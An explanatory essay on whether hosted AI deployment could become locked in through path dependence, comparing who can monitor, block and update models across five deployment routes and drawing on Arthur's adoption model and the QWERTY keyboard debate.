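# Path dependence in how AI is deployed, and what it means for safety monitoring

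## Where AI models run and who can see their use

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Running a large one takes a lot of memory. In *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, needs roughly 140 gigabytes to hold them in a standard 16-bit format, while a widely used data-centre chip has 80. Mainstream commercial models such as ChatGPT therefore run in data centres, and people reach them over the internet through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. This arrangement, in which the model runs on a provider's machines, is called hosted deployment. In local deployment, the model runs on hardware that the user controls, such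 as an organisation's own servers or a personal device.

Hosted deployment has the lead. That lead might become entrenched, as early leads in technology sometimes do, or it might disappear as hardware improves and developers publish more capable models for anyone to download.

Where a model runs matters for safety because three safety functions depend on having a host between the user and the model. Usage monitoring means recording and analysing how people use a model, whether or not the use is harmful. Misuse detection means finding harmful use and tracing it to an account or person that someone can stop. Model updates are changes to a model already in use, such as a repair, a new version or a withdrawal.

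Usage monitoring, misuse detection and model updates have different requirements. OpenRouter, a routing service that passes requests on to many models and hosts, monitors usage by sorting a small sample of prompts into categories for its published rankings. Unless the customer has agreed otherwise, it stores the results with no link to the account, so they can't be used to identify who is misusing a model. Misuse detection needs that link, and often a history of requests as well. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and that the pattern appears only when someone looks at the requests together. Updating a model requires control over which copy of it answers, but doesn't require reading any requests.

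Much existing safety practice assumes such control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reworks an earlier set of protocols because many of them assumed a developer who could restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. Proposals for regulation depend on it too. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews a line of work in which cloud companies would check their customers' identities, keep records and enforce rules on a government's behalf. It also reviews the objection that this would leave capable downloadable models ungoverned wherever they run outside the big clouds. Local use does have benefits. A hospital can keep clinical notes on its own premises, and a model on a phone works without a signal.

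### One request, five routes

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance firm pastes a customer's angry letter into a writing tool and asks for a polite reply. What happens to the letter depends on where the tool's AI model runs and who runs it.

In the simplest case, the tool sends the letter to a closed model, one whose developer does not release its parameters, and the developer also runs the model. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs, though OpenAI still keeps any image that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI knows the insurer as an account holder but may not know the claims handler, whom only the insurer can identify. OpenAI can refuse the request, close the account or replace the model, so all three safety functions rest with one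 company.

The insurer may prefer to buy the same model from a cloud company it already uses. Depending on the service, the company that holds the letter may then not be the one that built the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers OpenAI's closed models and Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic to those OpenAI models, and all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days, shares none of it with the developers, and may suspend customers who break the rules. Microsoft likewise does not give OpenAI access to prompts sent to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, but authorised Microsoft employees can read samples that its monitoring system has flagged. Anthropic, however, operates the Claude models on Azure itself and processes the data, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally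 available*.

Google's and Anthropic's published accounts of how customer data is handled on Google's cloud are hard to reconcile. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* requires customers who want Claude Fable 5 to agree to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic tells the same customers that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's automated tools inspect the data there, but neither company says this explicitly.

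A developer can also set the rules for data it does not hold. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for its most capable models on every cloud that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption for eligible customers, who are still subject to real-time misuse classifiers and enforcement.

The third route uses an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Instead of downloading it, the insurer can send the letter to a third-party host (a company that serves models it did not train), such as Fireworks AI. Under its *Zero Data Retention* policy, Fireworks by default holds prompts and answers to open models in temporary memory while it processes them and logs only metadata such as the number of tokens. One of its interfaces does store conversations for 30 days unless the customer switches this off. Fireworks knows which account is being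 used, can close it, and chooses which version of the model to run, but the original developer cannot see the insurer's use.

That light touch is a business decision, and other hosts decide differently. AWS's retention terms for OpenAI's closed models do not cover gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two of OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenRouter tells its users that Google may keep prompts to some of the open-weight models it hosts in order to prevent abuse. Using a router adds another party between the customer and the host, and OpenRouter notes that each host has its own retention policy.

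If the insurer installs the open-weight model on its own servers, the letter never leaves the firm's network. The firm's technical staff can log it, read it, block it and connect it to the claims handler by name, which is more than OpenAI could do, but the firm decides whether they do any of this. Such oversight can catch an employee who misuses the model, but if the firm itself misuses it, nobody outside can see. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer cannot see abuse or trace it to a source, and that a fix reaches the model only if the firm chooses to install it. Installing the model on bare machines rented from a cloud company is an intermediate case. The cloud company knows who its customer is and can switch the machines off, but it does not routinely handle the prompts.

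The last route is to run a model on the claims handler's own laptop, commonly with Ollama, a program for downloading and running open-weight models. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the company does not see prompts processed locally, though it may collect request counts and data about which models people download. An outsider may therefore know that a copy of a model exists but not what the handler uses it for.

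Even people who run models on their own devices can easily send requests to the cloud without noticing. Ollama offers cloud-hosted models through the same tool that runs local ones, and requests to the cloud models leave the laptop. Apple's AI features run on the device when possible and, as Chen and colleagues describe, send heavier requests to Apple's own cloud. The owner of a device also doesn't always choose the model on it. Apple warned software developers in February 2026 that its built-in language model would change when a person updated the operating system.

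The table shows what is usual for each route. "Can read" means technical access, which company policy may restrict. Some newer hosted services aim to detect misuse without letting staff see any of the text, as described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

| Arrangement | Who can read the prompt | Who knows the user's identity | Who can block the request | Who can change the model |
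|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model served by its developer | Developer | Developer knows the account; a customer firm knows the person | Developer | Developer |
| Closed model through a cloud company | Cloud company, sometimes the developer | Cloud company knows the account; a customer firm knows the person | Cloud company, sometimes the developer | Developer makes new versions; cloud company offers them |
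| Open-weight model served by a third-party host | Host | Host knows the account; a customer firm knows the person | Host | Host |
| Open-weight model on an organisation's own servers | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |
| Model on a personal device | The user | The user | The user | The user, or the maker of the operating system |

### Open-weight and local are different properties

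"Open-weight" describes who may have a copy of a model's parameters, while "local" describes whose machine does the computing. People often treat "open models" and "local models" as the same thing. An insurer can call a model from Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models, through a host such as Fireworks, install the same model on its own servers, or run a smaller Qwen model on a laptop. The parameters may be the same in the first two cases, but an outside company handles every prompt in the first and none in the second.

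A model can also run on a user's device without the user having chosen to download it. Apple's built-in model runs on the user's phone, but Apple delivers it as part of the operating system, on its own schedule.

Hosted open-weight models appeal to businesses because someone else maintains the chips, manages scaling and deals with breakdowns. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) hypothesizes that firms will adopt open-weight models faster than they start running models themselves. If that is right, open-weight use could rise sharply while most prompts still pass through a host, and figures for open-weight use would be a poor measure of how much activity has moved out of view.

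If a host closes a customer's account, the customer can still download the same open-weight model and run it at home, given adequate hardware. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern for this reason, and because users can remove the built-in safeguards fairly easily.

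### What it would mean for hosting to be locked in

Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, not only on present costs and preferences. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives the example of railway track width. The English engineer George Stephenson had worked with coal tramways near Newcastle whose rails lay 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he used the same gauge for the early railways he built. Later engineers have usually preferred a wider gauge, but more than half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's, including some where trains run at 300 kilometres an hour.

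The gauge has outlasted all of the original equipment because each new line gained by matching the lines it connected to, and the more track there was in one gauge, the greater the gain. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. A railway that wanted to change later faced a switching cost, which is the money, time and lost work of moving from one option to another. It had to replace both track and wheels, and it would then no longer fit its neighbours. The result was lock-in, a state in which adopters acting separately do not switch even if another option would serve them as well or better. W. Brian Arthur, one of the economists who developed the idea, built a model in which small early accidents decide which technology becomes locked in.

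Hosting is path dependent if many users would stay with it after its cost advantage had gone, because of what they and everyone else had built around it. Its popularity alone does not prove this kind of lock-in. If firms use hosted models only because the best models do not fit on their own machines, then current costs fully explain their choice, and cheaper memory would reverse it.

It also matters what users would be locked in to. One possibility is a vendor. An insurer that has tuned its prompts and software to OpenAI's models may find it tedious to switch to Anthropic's. If it does switch, its requests still go to a hosted model, and a closed-model developer or its cloud partner still monitors them for abuse. However, neither company then has the full history of the insurer's requests.

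A second possibility is lock-in to closed models. An insurer can escape this by sending its requests to Qwen, an open-weight model, on Fireworks. Fireworks could still monitor the traffic, but it keeps records differently from a closed-model provider, and the model's developer would not see the requests.

The third kind of lock-in is to hosting itself, and it bears most directly on safety. Only moving to the firm's own servers or to personal devices hides requests from every outside company. This lock-in would therefore have some benefit for anyone who relies on hosts to detect misuse, even if users paid more or gave up privacy as a result. Economists tend to focus on such possible harms to adopters when they discuss lock-in.

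Evidence about one of the three can mislead about another. A firm that changes vendor every month is not locked in to a vendor, but it may never have considered buying a server. Routing services act as what economists call a converter, a device or standard that lets users of one technology work with another. They make it easy to leave any single vendor or host, which may also remove one of the reasons customers would have had to leave hosting altogether.

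## Economic models of adoption and what they predict

By the end of the nineteenth century, economists knew that increasing returns could let one firm take a whole market, but they couldn't predict which one. Alfred Marshall's answer in 1890 was whichever firm got a good start. Arthur (1983) modeled the start itself in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page counts more than 13,000 citations since then and credits Arthur with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions.

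The 1983 paper begins with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time. The drivers don't care whether they keep left or right, but each benefits from using the side that most others use. Traffic is mixed at first, until one side happens to get far enough ahead that everyone else joins it. Nobody could have predicted which side it would be, and it would be a mistake to explain the result afterwards by that side's merits.

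### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Each user keeps the old machine until it breaks, then must choose A or B permanently. Half of users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but all users value each technology more the more people have already adopted it.

For a user of the first type, A is worth a + r·n(A) and B is worth b + r·n(B). The terms a and b are what the technologies are worth to that user before anyone has adopted them, and a is larger than b. The numbers of earlier adopters are n(A) and n(B), and each earlier adopter of a technology adds r to its worth. The second type has its own values, with b larger than a.

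Everyone, including an outside observer, knows the payoffs. The only thing the observer doesn't know is the order in which the old machines will break. Arthur's "historical small events" are facts of this kind, too detailed for the observer's model to include. To the observer, each new adopter is therefore equally likely to be of either type, and the quantity to track is the lead, d, the number of A adopters minus the number of B adopters.

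If r is zero, returns are constant. The first type always takes A and the second always takes B, so d follows a random walk. The typical lead grows only with the square root of the number of arrivals, so the market shares approach an even split. After 10,000 arrivals, the lead is typically around 100, and the shares are about 50.5% and 49.5%.

If r is negative, returns diminish. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. When A gets too far ahead, even its natural supporters choose B, which shrinks A's lead. The walk therefore has reflecting barriers, and the two technologies share the market.

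With increasing returns, r is positive and the barriers have the opposite effect. Once A is far enough ahead, even users who naturally prefer B choose A. Each such choice adds to A's lead, which gives the next user more reason to choose A. The barrier is absorbing, meaning that the walk never comes back from it. There is another absorbing barrier on B's side, and the random walk eventually reaches one of the two with probability one.

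Arthur names four properties that a market can lose under increasing returns. The first is predictability, because an observer who knows supply and demand completely can be sure that one technology will take the market but can't tell which. The second is flexibility, because a small tax or subsidy changes nobody's choice after lock-in. The third is ergodicity, which here means that the final market shares are the same whatever order adopters arrive in. Under increasing returns, a different order can lead to different shares. The fourth is efficiency. The outcome may be inefficient because the losing technology might have benefited its users more if as many people had adopted it.

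Arthur concludes that a government that clearly favours one technology does best to support it at the start. Later, a small subsidy to the trailing technology has no effect, and one large enough to work may drive out the leading one.

### Hosted against local, with numbers

Suppose the two technologies are hosted and local deployment. Capability-first users mostly want the best answers. Control-first users, such as a hospital handling clinical notes, mostly want to keep their data and choose their own model. The values below are invented to show the mechanism.

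| User | Value of hosted | Value of local |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-first | 10 + 0.1 for each past hosted adoption | 6 + 0.1 for each past local adoption |
| Control-first | 5 + 0.1 for each past hosted adoption | 8 + 0.1 for each past local adoption |

Control-first users start with a preference of 3 for local. They choose hosted when its lead, d, exceeds 30, because the lead is then worth more than 3. Capability-first users start with a preference of 4 for hosted and choose local when d falls below −40. Between those points, both groups follow their natural preference.

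Because d is a whole number, the walk ends at 31 or −41. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that restates the model as a Markov chain, treats this as the gambler's ruin problem. If both types are equally likely to arrive, the chance that hosting wins is the distance from the current lead to the lower barrier, divided by the distance between the barriers. From d = 0, that is 41/72, or 57%. A lead of 20 adoptions, which could come from luck alone, raises it to 61/72, or 85%. But starting from d = 0, the walk takes an average of 1,271 adoptions to reach a barrier, so the race can look open for a long time.

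These odds depend heavily on the two types being equally common. If 52% of arrivals are capability-first, the chance that hosting wins from a level start rises from 57% to about 97%, and at 55% it is above 99.9%. Someone who knew the mix of users could then predict the winner, and the small events would hardly matter. History would still matter, because hosting's lead would hold even if most later arrivals were control-first.

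The order in which users arrive also matters, even when the types balance in the long run. If the first 31 arrivals are all capability-first, even the control-first users who come later are better off choosing hosting. Klemperer (2004), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls the general pattern "excess early power", meaning that early adopters' tastes count for more than later adopters' tastes. This could apply to AI if students and programmers adopted chatbots while hospitals and banks were still doing legal reviews.

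Now suppose hosting is 100 adoptions ahead. Past use gives it a bonus of 10 over local models, so capability-first users prefer it by 14 and control-first users by 7. If local models improve by 5, both groups still choose hosting. If they improve by 8, control-first users switch back to local models and the outcome is uncertain again, though hosting still has an 85% chance of taking the market. Local models must improve by more than 14 to win every new adopter immediately, and that threshold rises by 0.1 with each further hosted adoption.

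All of this assumes that returns rise without limit. Suppose instead that the bonus from past use stops growing at 5, which each option reaches after 50 adoptions. Hosting's advantage from past use can then never exceed 5. An improvement of more than 2 in local models is always enough to win new control-first users, and an improvement of more than 9 wins everyone. If local models improve by 2.5, control-first users begin to choose them, local models build up their own bonus of 5, and the two bonuses cancel. The market then splits by users' natural preferences. With a ceiling below 3, hosting could never have won the control-first users.

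Arthur finds that two technologies can share a market once their returns have levelled off. Differences between users can also keep a market shared. Arthur notes that two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted until the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of raw cotton. The ring frame was more efficient but needed a narrow range of grades, while the mule could handle a wider one.

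### Whether anyone would see a bad outcome coming

In the example above, each outcome suits one type of user, so neither is plainly a mistake. Arthur's 1989 article gives a case in which identical users end up with less as a group than they could have had. Technology A gives the first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 and rises by 3. Each would reach 13 after thirty adoptions, and from then on B's payoff would be higher. But the first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody adopts B. With smoothly rising payoffs, a hundred users would receive a total of 1,885 if they all chose B, compared with 1,495 if they all chose A.

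Liebowitz and Margolis reply in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that this story makes users, and everyone who might profit from them, strangely short-sighted. If every user's payoff depends on the final number of users, and they can all see the table, they will choose B from the start. If early users never share in the later gains, nobody wants to adopt either technology first, so someone has to pay them to. The owner of B can do that best, by selling below cost at first and recovering the money from the larger gains later. A bad outcome can therefore last only if someone knows that B is better but fails to profit from that knowledge.

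Liebowitz and Margolis sort path dependence into three degrees. In the first, history matters but does no harm. In the second, people later regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. In the third, people failed to take a better option that was known and feasible. They argue that only the third is a market failure, and they doubt that it is common. Puffert answers that users and suppliers of a new technology usually can't know the later payoffs, and that lock-in can happen before anyone finds out. Puffert also points out that market failure was never the main concern of the economists who developed the idea of path dependence.

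The objection has some force for AI, because local use has potential sponsors in the companies that make phones, laptops and graphics chips, which would gain from it and could afford to subsidise it. But nobody knows how good local models would be after the same investment as hosted ones, so a regrettable lock-in to hosting would most likely be of the second degree. The payoffs also leave out benefits and harms to people who aren't choosing between hosted and local deployment, such as the benefit to the intended victim when a host stops a fraud. A market could therefore be efficient for its users and still have too much or too little hosting for everyone else.

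### Networks, expectations and installed bases

Arthur's users look only at past adoptions, but the buyers in Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) have to guess how many others will join them. A larger network can benefit buyers directly, as with telephones; indirectly, as when a popular computer attracts more software; or through service, as when a common make of car is easier to get repaired. In each case a buyer will pay some basic amount plus an amount that rises with the expected size of the network. An outcome is an equilibrium only if the buyers' guesses turn out to be right.

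With the same costs and tastes, several different expectations about which firm buyers will choose can each turn out to be right. Suppose two identical firms sell incompatible products that cost nothing to make. The keenest buyer would pay 10 for a product with no other users, and the amounts other buyers would pay are spread evenly below that. A network of seven or more customers adds about 12 to what anyone would pay. If buyers expect everyone to join the first firm, it sells 11 units at a price of 11, and the second would have to pay people to take its product. If they expect everyone to join the second firm, the results are reversed. If they expect an even split, each firm sells about 7.3 units at a price of about 7.3.

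When all products are compatible, Katz and Shapiro find only one equilibrium, in which the firms share the market equally. Firms with large networks or strong reputations therefore tend to resist compatibility, even when it would benefit the market as a whole. Smaller rivals tend to want it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

Direct network effects look weak for language models. A model doesn't help an insurer write better replies to complaints just because another firm uses it too. Indirect effects are easier to find, because a widely used model tends to have more software that connects it to the insurer's records and more consultants who already know it. Expectations also matter, because a firm planning to run its own models has to guess whether developers will keep publishing good ones. If it guesses wrong, it can still use the models it has downloaded, though they will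 become outdated.

The people who already use a technology, its installed base, can slow a change or speed it up. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) model a gradual move to a new standard. The first users to switch suffer most from being temporarily incompatible with everyone else, so a worthwhile change may not happen, which the paper calls excess inertia. But users who do switch ignore the harm to those left behind on the old technology, so a change can also go ahead when it isn't worthwhile, which the paper calls excess momentum. Katz and Shapiro (1992), in *Product Introduction with Network Externalities*, likewise give conditions under which a market adopts a new, incompatible technology too readily. We therefore can't conclude from theory alone that an established technology will last too long.

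An insurer that moves its models in-house suffers little of the incompatibility that these papers describe, because everyone else can still read its letters. It may have trouble finding staff and suppliers for an unusual set-up, though firms that follow will find them more easily. This problem is much milder than owning trains that don't fit the neighbours' track.

### Switching costs and converters

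A switching cost can hold a customer even if nobody else uses the product. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes switching costs, which give a seller power over its existing buyers, from network effects, which give it power over other buyers. Klemperer traces switching costs to investments that are specific to one seller, such as learning its software, and that the customer would have to repeat with a new seller. The insurer's tuned prompts are one such investment.

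Sellers know that switching costs discourage customers from leaving, so they compete hard for new ones with introductory offers and prices below cost, then raise prices once those customers have settled in. If a seller must charge everyone the same price, the one with the most settled customers has the most to gain from a high price, and Klemperer observes that its market share then tends to shrink. A high price also gives newcomers room to undercut it. Switching costs thus help a large hosted vendor keep its existing customers, but do less to stop a rival from winning people who have not yet chosen a vendor.

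Klemperer also finds a bias towards technologies with a single owner over open ones that nobody owns, such as the Linux operating system, because a single owner can cut prices early to win the market. Closed hosted models have such owners, but local deployment has no single owner, and a phone maker that pays for better on-device models may also benefit rivals that use the same software.

Converters weaken both kinds of lock-in, but they may help one side more than the other. David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, study the rotary converter, which could turn direct current into alternating current or the reverse equally well. They nonetheless link it to the replacement of direct current by alternating current in American electricity supply between 1890 and 1910.

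The worked example shows how a converter can have such lopsided effects. First, suppose that a converter links hosted and local models, so that users of each get half the benefit of the other's adoptions. An interface that lets the same software call either kind of model might do this. The barriers then move out from 30 and −40 to 60 and −80. When hosted models lead by 100, local models have to improve by more than 9 to win everyone, down from more than 14 without the converter.

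Suppose instead that the converter links only hosted vendors, as a routing service does. Two vendors have 25 customers each, and local deployment has 10 users. Without the router, a control-first user values either vendor at 7.5 and local at 9, so they choose local. With the router, tools built for one vendor's customers also work for the other's. This raises each vendor's value to 10, so the same user chooses a hosted vendor. The router makes it easier to switch between vendors, but it also makes users less likely to leave hosting for local deployment.

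According to *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (Farrell and Saloner, 1992), converters can sometimes make the market outcome worse, and a technology's only supplier may have reason to make conversion costly. A closed-model vendor could do so by adding useful features that work only through its own interface.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

Arthur's users choose once and keep the result. Users of a language model can choose again at every request, so an insurer that sent yesterday's letter to one company can send today's to another. This removes the simplest source of persistence, but lock-in can still occur when the benefit of a choice depends on what others are choosing now. The drivers on Arthur's island choose a side of the road every time they set out, yet they are locked in because each needs to match the others. Direct network effects between users of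 language models look weak, so frequent choice should loosen lock-in considerably, except where users have invested in tools or skills.

Frequent choice also affects hosted and local deployment unequally. A hosted account with no minimum spend is easy to drop. A server is a large purchase, but once a firm has bought it, each further request costs little more than electricity and upkeep. Puffert calls this kind of persistence the most trivial form of path dependence, because it ends when the equipment wears out. While it lasts, it favours whichever option needed the large purchase, so a firm that has bought servers will tend to stay local for some years, just as one that has committed to a long contract for hosted computing will tend to stay hosted.

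Another assumption is that adopting one technology means not adopting the other. But a firm can send difficult questions to a hosted model and keep sensitive records on a local one, and many users work with more than one model. It may then make more sense to treat each request, rather than each adopter, as an arrival. Some requests are capability-first and others control-first, even when they come from the same user, and a firm that already has both systems can send each request to the one that handles it better. If the firm also writes its software to work with both, its spending on tools makes both more valuable. A small firm may not want to pay to maintain two systems, however.

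Another assumption of the model is that each technology benefits only from its own adoption, but progress in hosted models also improves open-weight ones. Developers read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and train small models on the answers of large ones. OpenAI sells closed models but has also published open-weight ones.

Suppose that local gets half the benefit of every hosted adoption and that nothing flows back. In a market that starts level, local becomes as attractive as hosted to capability-first users after about 160 adoptions, and it almost always wins. But if hosted already has 110 adoptions to local's 10, it still beats local by 1.5 for control-first users and by 8.5 for the rest. Every new user then chooses hosted, and its lead keeps growing, though half as fast as it would without the spillover. At that stage the spillover makes a later switch to local easier but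 does not cause one.

The calculation overstates the advantage of local deployment, because third-party hosts can also serve the better open-weight models. Spillovers from closed to open models directly weaken lock-in to closed models, but they weaken lock-in to hosting only to the extent that the improved models can run on users' own machines.

Arthur's model also assumes that technologies improve only when people adopt them, but computer hardware improves for many other reasons. If better chips improve local models steadily, and faster than new users improve hosted ones, local models can catch up even while every new user chooses hosted.

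### Feedback loops on each side

Different sources of increasing returns would entrench different things. The entries below describe mechanisms that could operate in AI but do not estimate how strong each one is.

| Source of returns | How hosted use could feed on itself | How local use could feed on itself | What the hosted loop entrenches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving scale | More requests keep expensive chips busy and lower the cost of each answer | Staff of one organisation share a server | Hosting, and the largest hosts most of all |
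| Data from use | Logs and ratings show where a model fails, and the developer improves it | An organisation tunes its own copy on its own records | Mainly the vendor |
| Tools | Programmers write software for the interfaces that most customers use | Volunteers and firms improve programs that run models on ordinary machines | The vendor if the interface is its own; hosting if many hosts share it |
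| Skills | Staff learn one model's habits and never learn to run a server | Technicians learn to install, secure and maintain models | The vendor for prompting skills; hosting for missing technical ones |
| Hardware | Large orders pay for better data-centre chips | Demand for local AI leads makers to add memory to laptops and phones | Hosting |

Serving scale looks like the most important of these for hosting itself. When a customer switches vendors, the first one loses some business, but the requests still help to fill a data centre somewhere. The benefit probably has a limit, since a host whose chips are already busy gains less from the next customer. It could even reverse if data centres competing for electricity and memory chips push up their prices, as in Arthur's example of dam sites.

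Two things weaken the feedback loop from usage data. A vendor can learn only from data that it keeps and may lawfully use, and hosts such as Fireworks do not store most prompts to open models by default. What a vendor learns can also leak to rivals through its model's answers. Even a strong loop would tie customers only to a vendor with better data, and would give an open-weight host without such data no advantage over the insurer's own server.

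Skills may matter more than their place in the table suggests. A firm that never hires anyone who can run a model may be unable to leave hosting even when leaving would be profitable. Each such firm also gives technicians a little less reason to learn the work, which makes skilled technicians scarcer for other firms. The effect can also run the other way, when a few firms with their own servers train people whom others later hire.

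A tool can benefit both local and cloud use. Ollama handles both kinds of model, so a programmer who builds on it improves both kinds of use. In terms of the worked example, Ollama is a converter that moves the barriers outward.

Of the things that make local AI better, hardware depends least on people choosing local AI. Buyers want laptops with more memory for video editing and games, and phone makers improve their chips every year to sell new phones. A long lead for hosted AI would therefore slow hardware progress less than a model based only on past adoptions implies.

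## Disputed historical cases of lock-in

Arthur's model shows that a market could settle on the worse of two technologies. Economists have argued for decades about whether this has ever actually happened, mostly over the case of the typewriter keyboard.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY keyboard layout to a mechanical fault. Christopher Latham Sholes filed for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Each key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, and bars that rose in quick succession tended to jam. The typist could not see the printing point, so a stuck bar might print the same letter repeatedly before the typist noticed. Sholes began with an alphabetical keyboard and spent six years rearranging it to reduce jamming. Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout.

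QWERTY's early lead was small. A QWERTY typewriter cost $125, and David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 of them at the start of the 1880s. Some rival typewriters had no typebars, and two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, sold well with a keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

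David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. He says typists learned it on Remington's layout from the start. Typists wanted to know the layout most offices had, and offices wanted the one most typists knew. Typists could not easily relearn, but by the 1890s manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists. David concludes that the industry standardised too early on "the wrong system" and that separate decisions by buyers and typists then kept it there.

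August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a later keyboard that was meant to be faster and less tiring than QWERTY. As evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system, David cites US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

### What the typing tests measured

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, report finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. They retold the argument for general readers in a 1996 Reason article, *Typing Errors*, which describes a long search for the Navy report. The Library of Congress and the National Archives could not produce it, but Dvorak International had a copy.

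In the Navy's 1944 test, fourteen typists who started at 32 words a minute retrained on Dvorak machines and reached 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others, who started at 29 words a minute, had further training on QWERTY and gained 28%. The report does not explain how the Navy chose either group, and it gives intelligence and dexterity scores only for the Dvorak group. The Navy also measured the two gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hides any improvement within those tests. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was serving in the Navy at the time and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

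Earle Strong, who reported Dvorak's role, ran a more careful test for the US General Services Administration in 1956. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) points out that the Dvorak typists were also less accurate. The sample was small, but an employer deciding whether to retrain its staff would learn far more from Strong's test than from the Navy's.

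Later trials found small differences. In 1973, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists had recovered at most 97.6% of their old QWERTY speed after 100 hours of Dvorak training. Neither trial gave a comparison group extra practice on QWERTY. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West had eight experienced typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4.0% faster.

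If this 4% held for ordinary office work, a typist who gave up 100 hours to retrain would need 2,500 hours of typing to make up the lost output, more than a year of full-time work, so an employer could reasonably refuse. But someone who has never typed has to learn one layout or another, and would gain the 4% without any extra training. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, makes a related argument about three studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite as showing no clear advantage. Dvorak was ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% in those studies, and Kay argues that an edge of that size should win customers in an ordinary competitive market unless something prevents it. The retraining trials discredit the Navy's ten-day figure, but they don't explain why beginners kept learning QWERTY.

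### Rival machines and jamming typebars

Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the early history too. In a popular version of the story, QWERTY won because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist in the world, happened to use a Remington when he won a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. Their Reason article draws on newspaper reports of many other contests. In February 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout, and George McBride typed 129 a minute on the same make while blindfolded. At a New York contest a few weeks after Cincinnati, McGurrin barely beat May Orr, typing 95.8 words a minute to her 95.2. Touch typing was therefore less closely tied to QWERTY than David's account implies, and one contest is unlikely to have decided which layout won.

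The contests show that rival keyboards had a fair chance in the 1880s, but not why manufacturers later gave them up. Liebowitz and Margolis infer that the other layouts had no real advantage. They add that converting an old typewriter cost only $5 in the 1930s, so a better layout could have spread cheaply. David uses cheap conversion to support the opposite conclusion, because it let rival manufacturers switch to QWERTY.

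In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay asked instead how well the layout suited the machines. On early Remingtons the typebars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. QWERTY mostly put together letters that rarely follow each other in English. Kay worked out which letters would have been neighbours on an 1896 Remington under different layouts, then counted how often those pairs occur in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. A risky pair would come up about once in 860 words with QWERTY, once in 27 with Dvorak's layout, and once in 14 with an alphabetical one.

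This finding makes it hard to call QWERTY a poor choice for the machines of the 1870s. But it fits David's own statement that Sholes was trying to prevent jams, and Kay at first presented it as strong support for David and Arthur, because an excellent solution to a temporary problem had outlasted the problem. Galbraith and Kay now use much the same finding to argue that QWERTY is not a case of path dependence.

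Galbraith and Kay also examined about 600 letters and other papers connected with Sholes and his business partner, James Densmore. Few mention the keyboard. Galbraith and Kay attribute this to the partners' wish to keep its design principle a trade secret, but the partners might also have thought the layout a minor matter. In November 1872, typing only his second letter on a changed keyboard, Densmore told his stepson that the change made little or no difference, though it was better to have all the machines alike.

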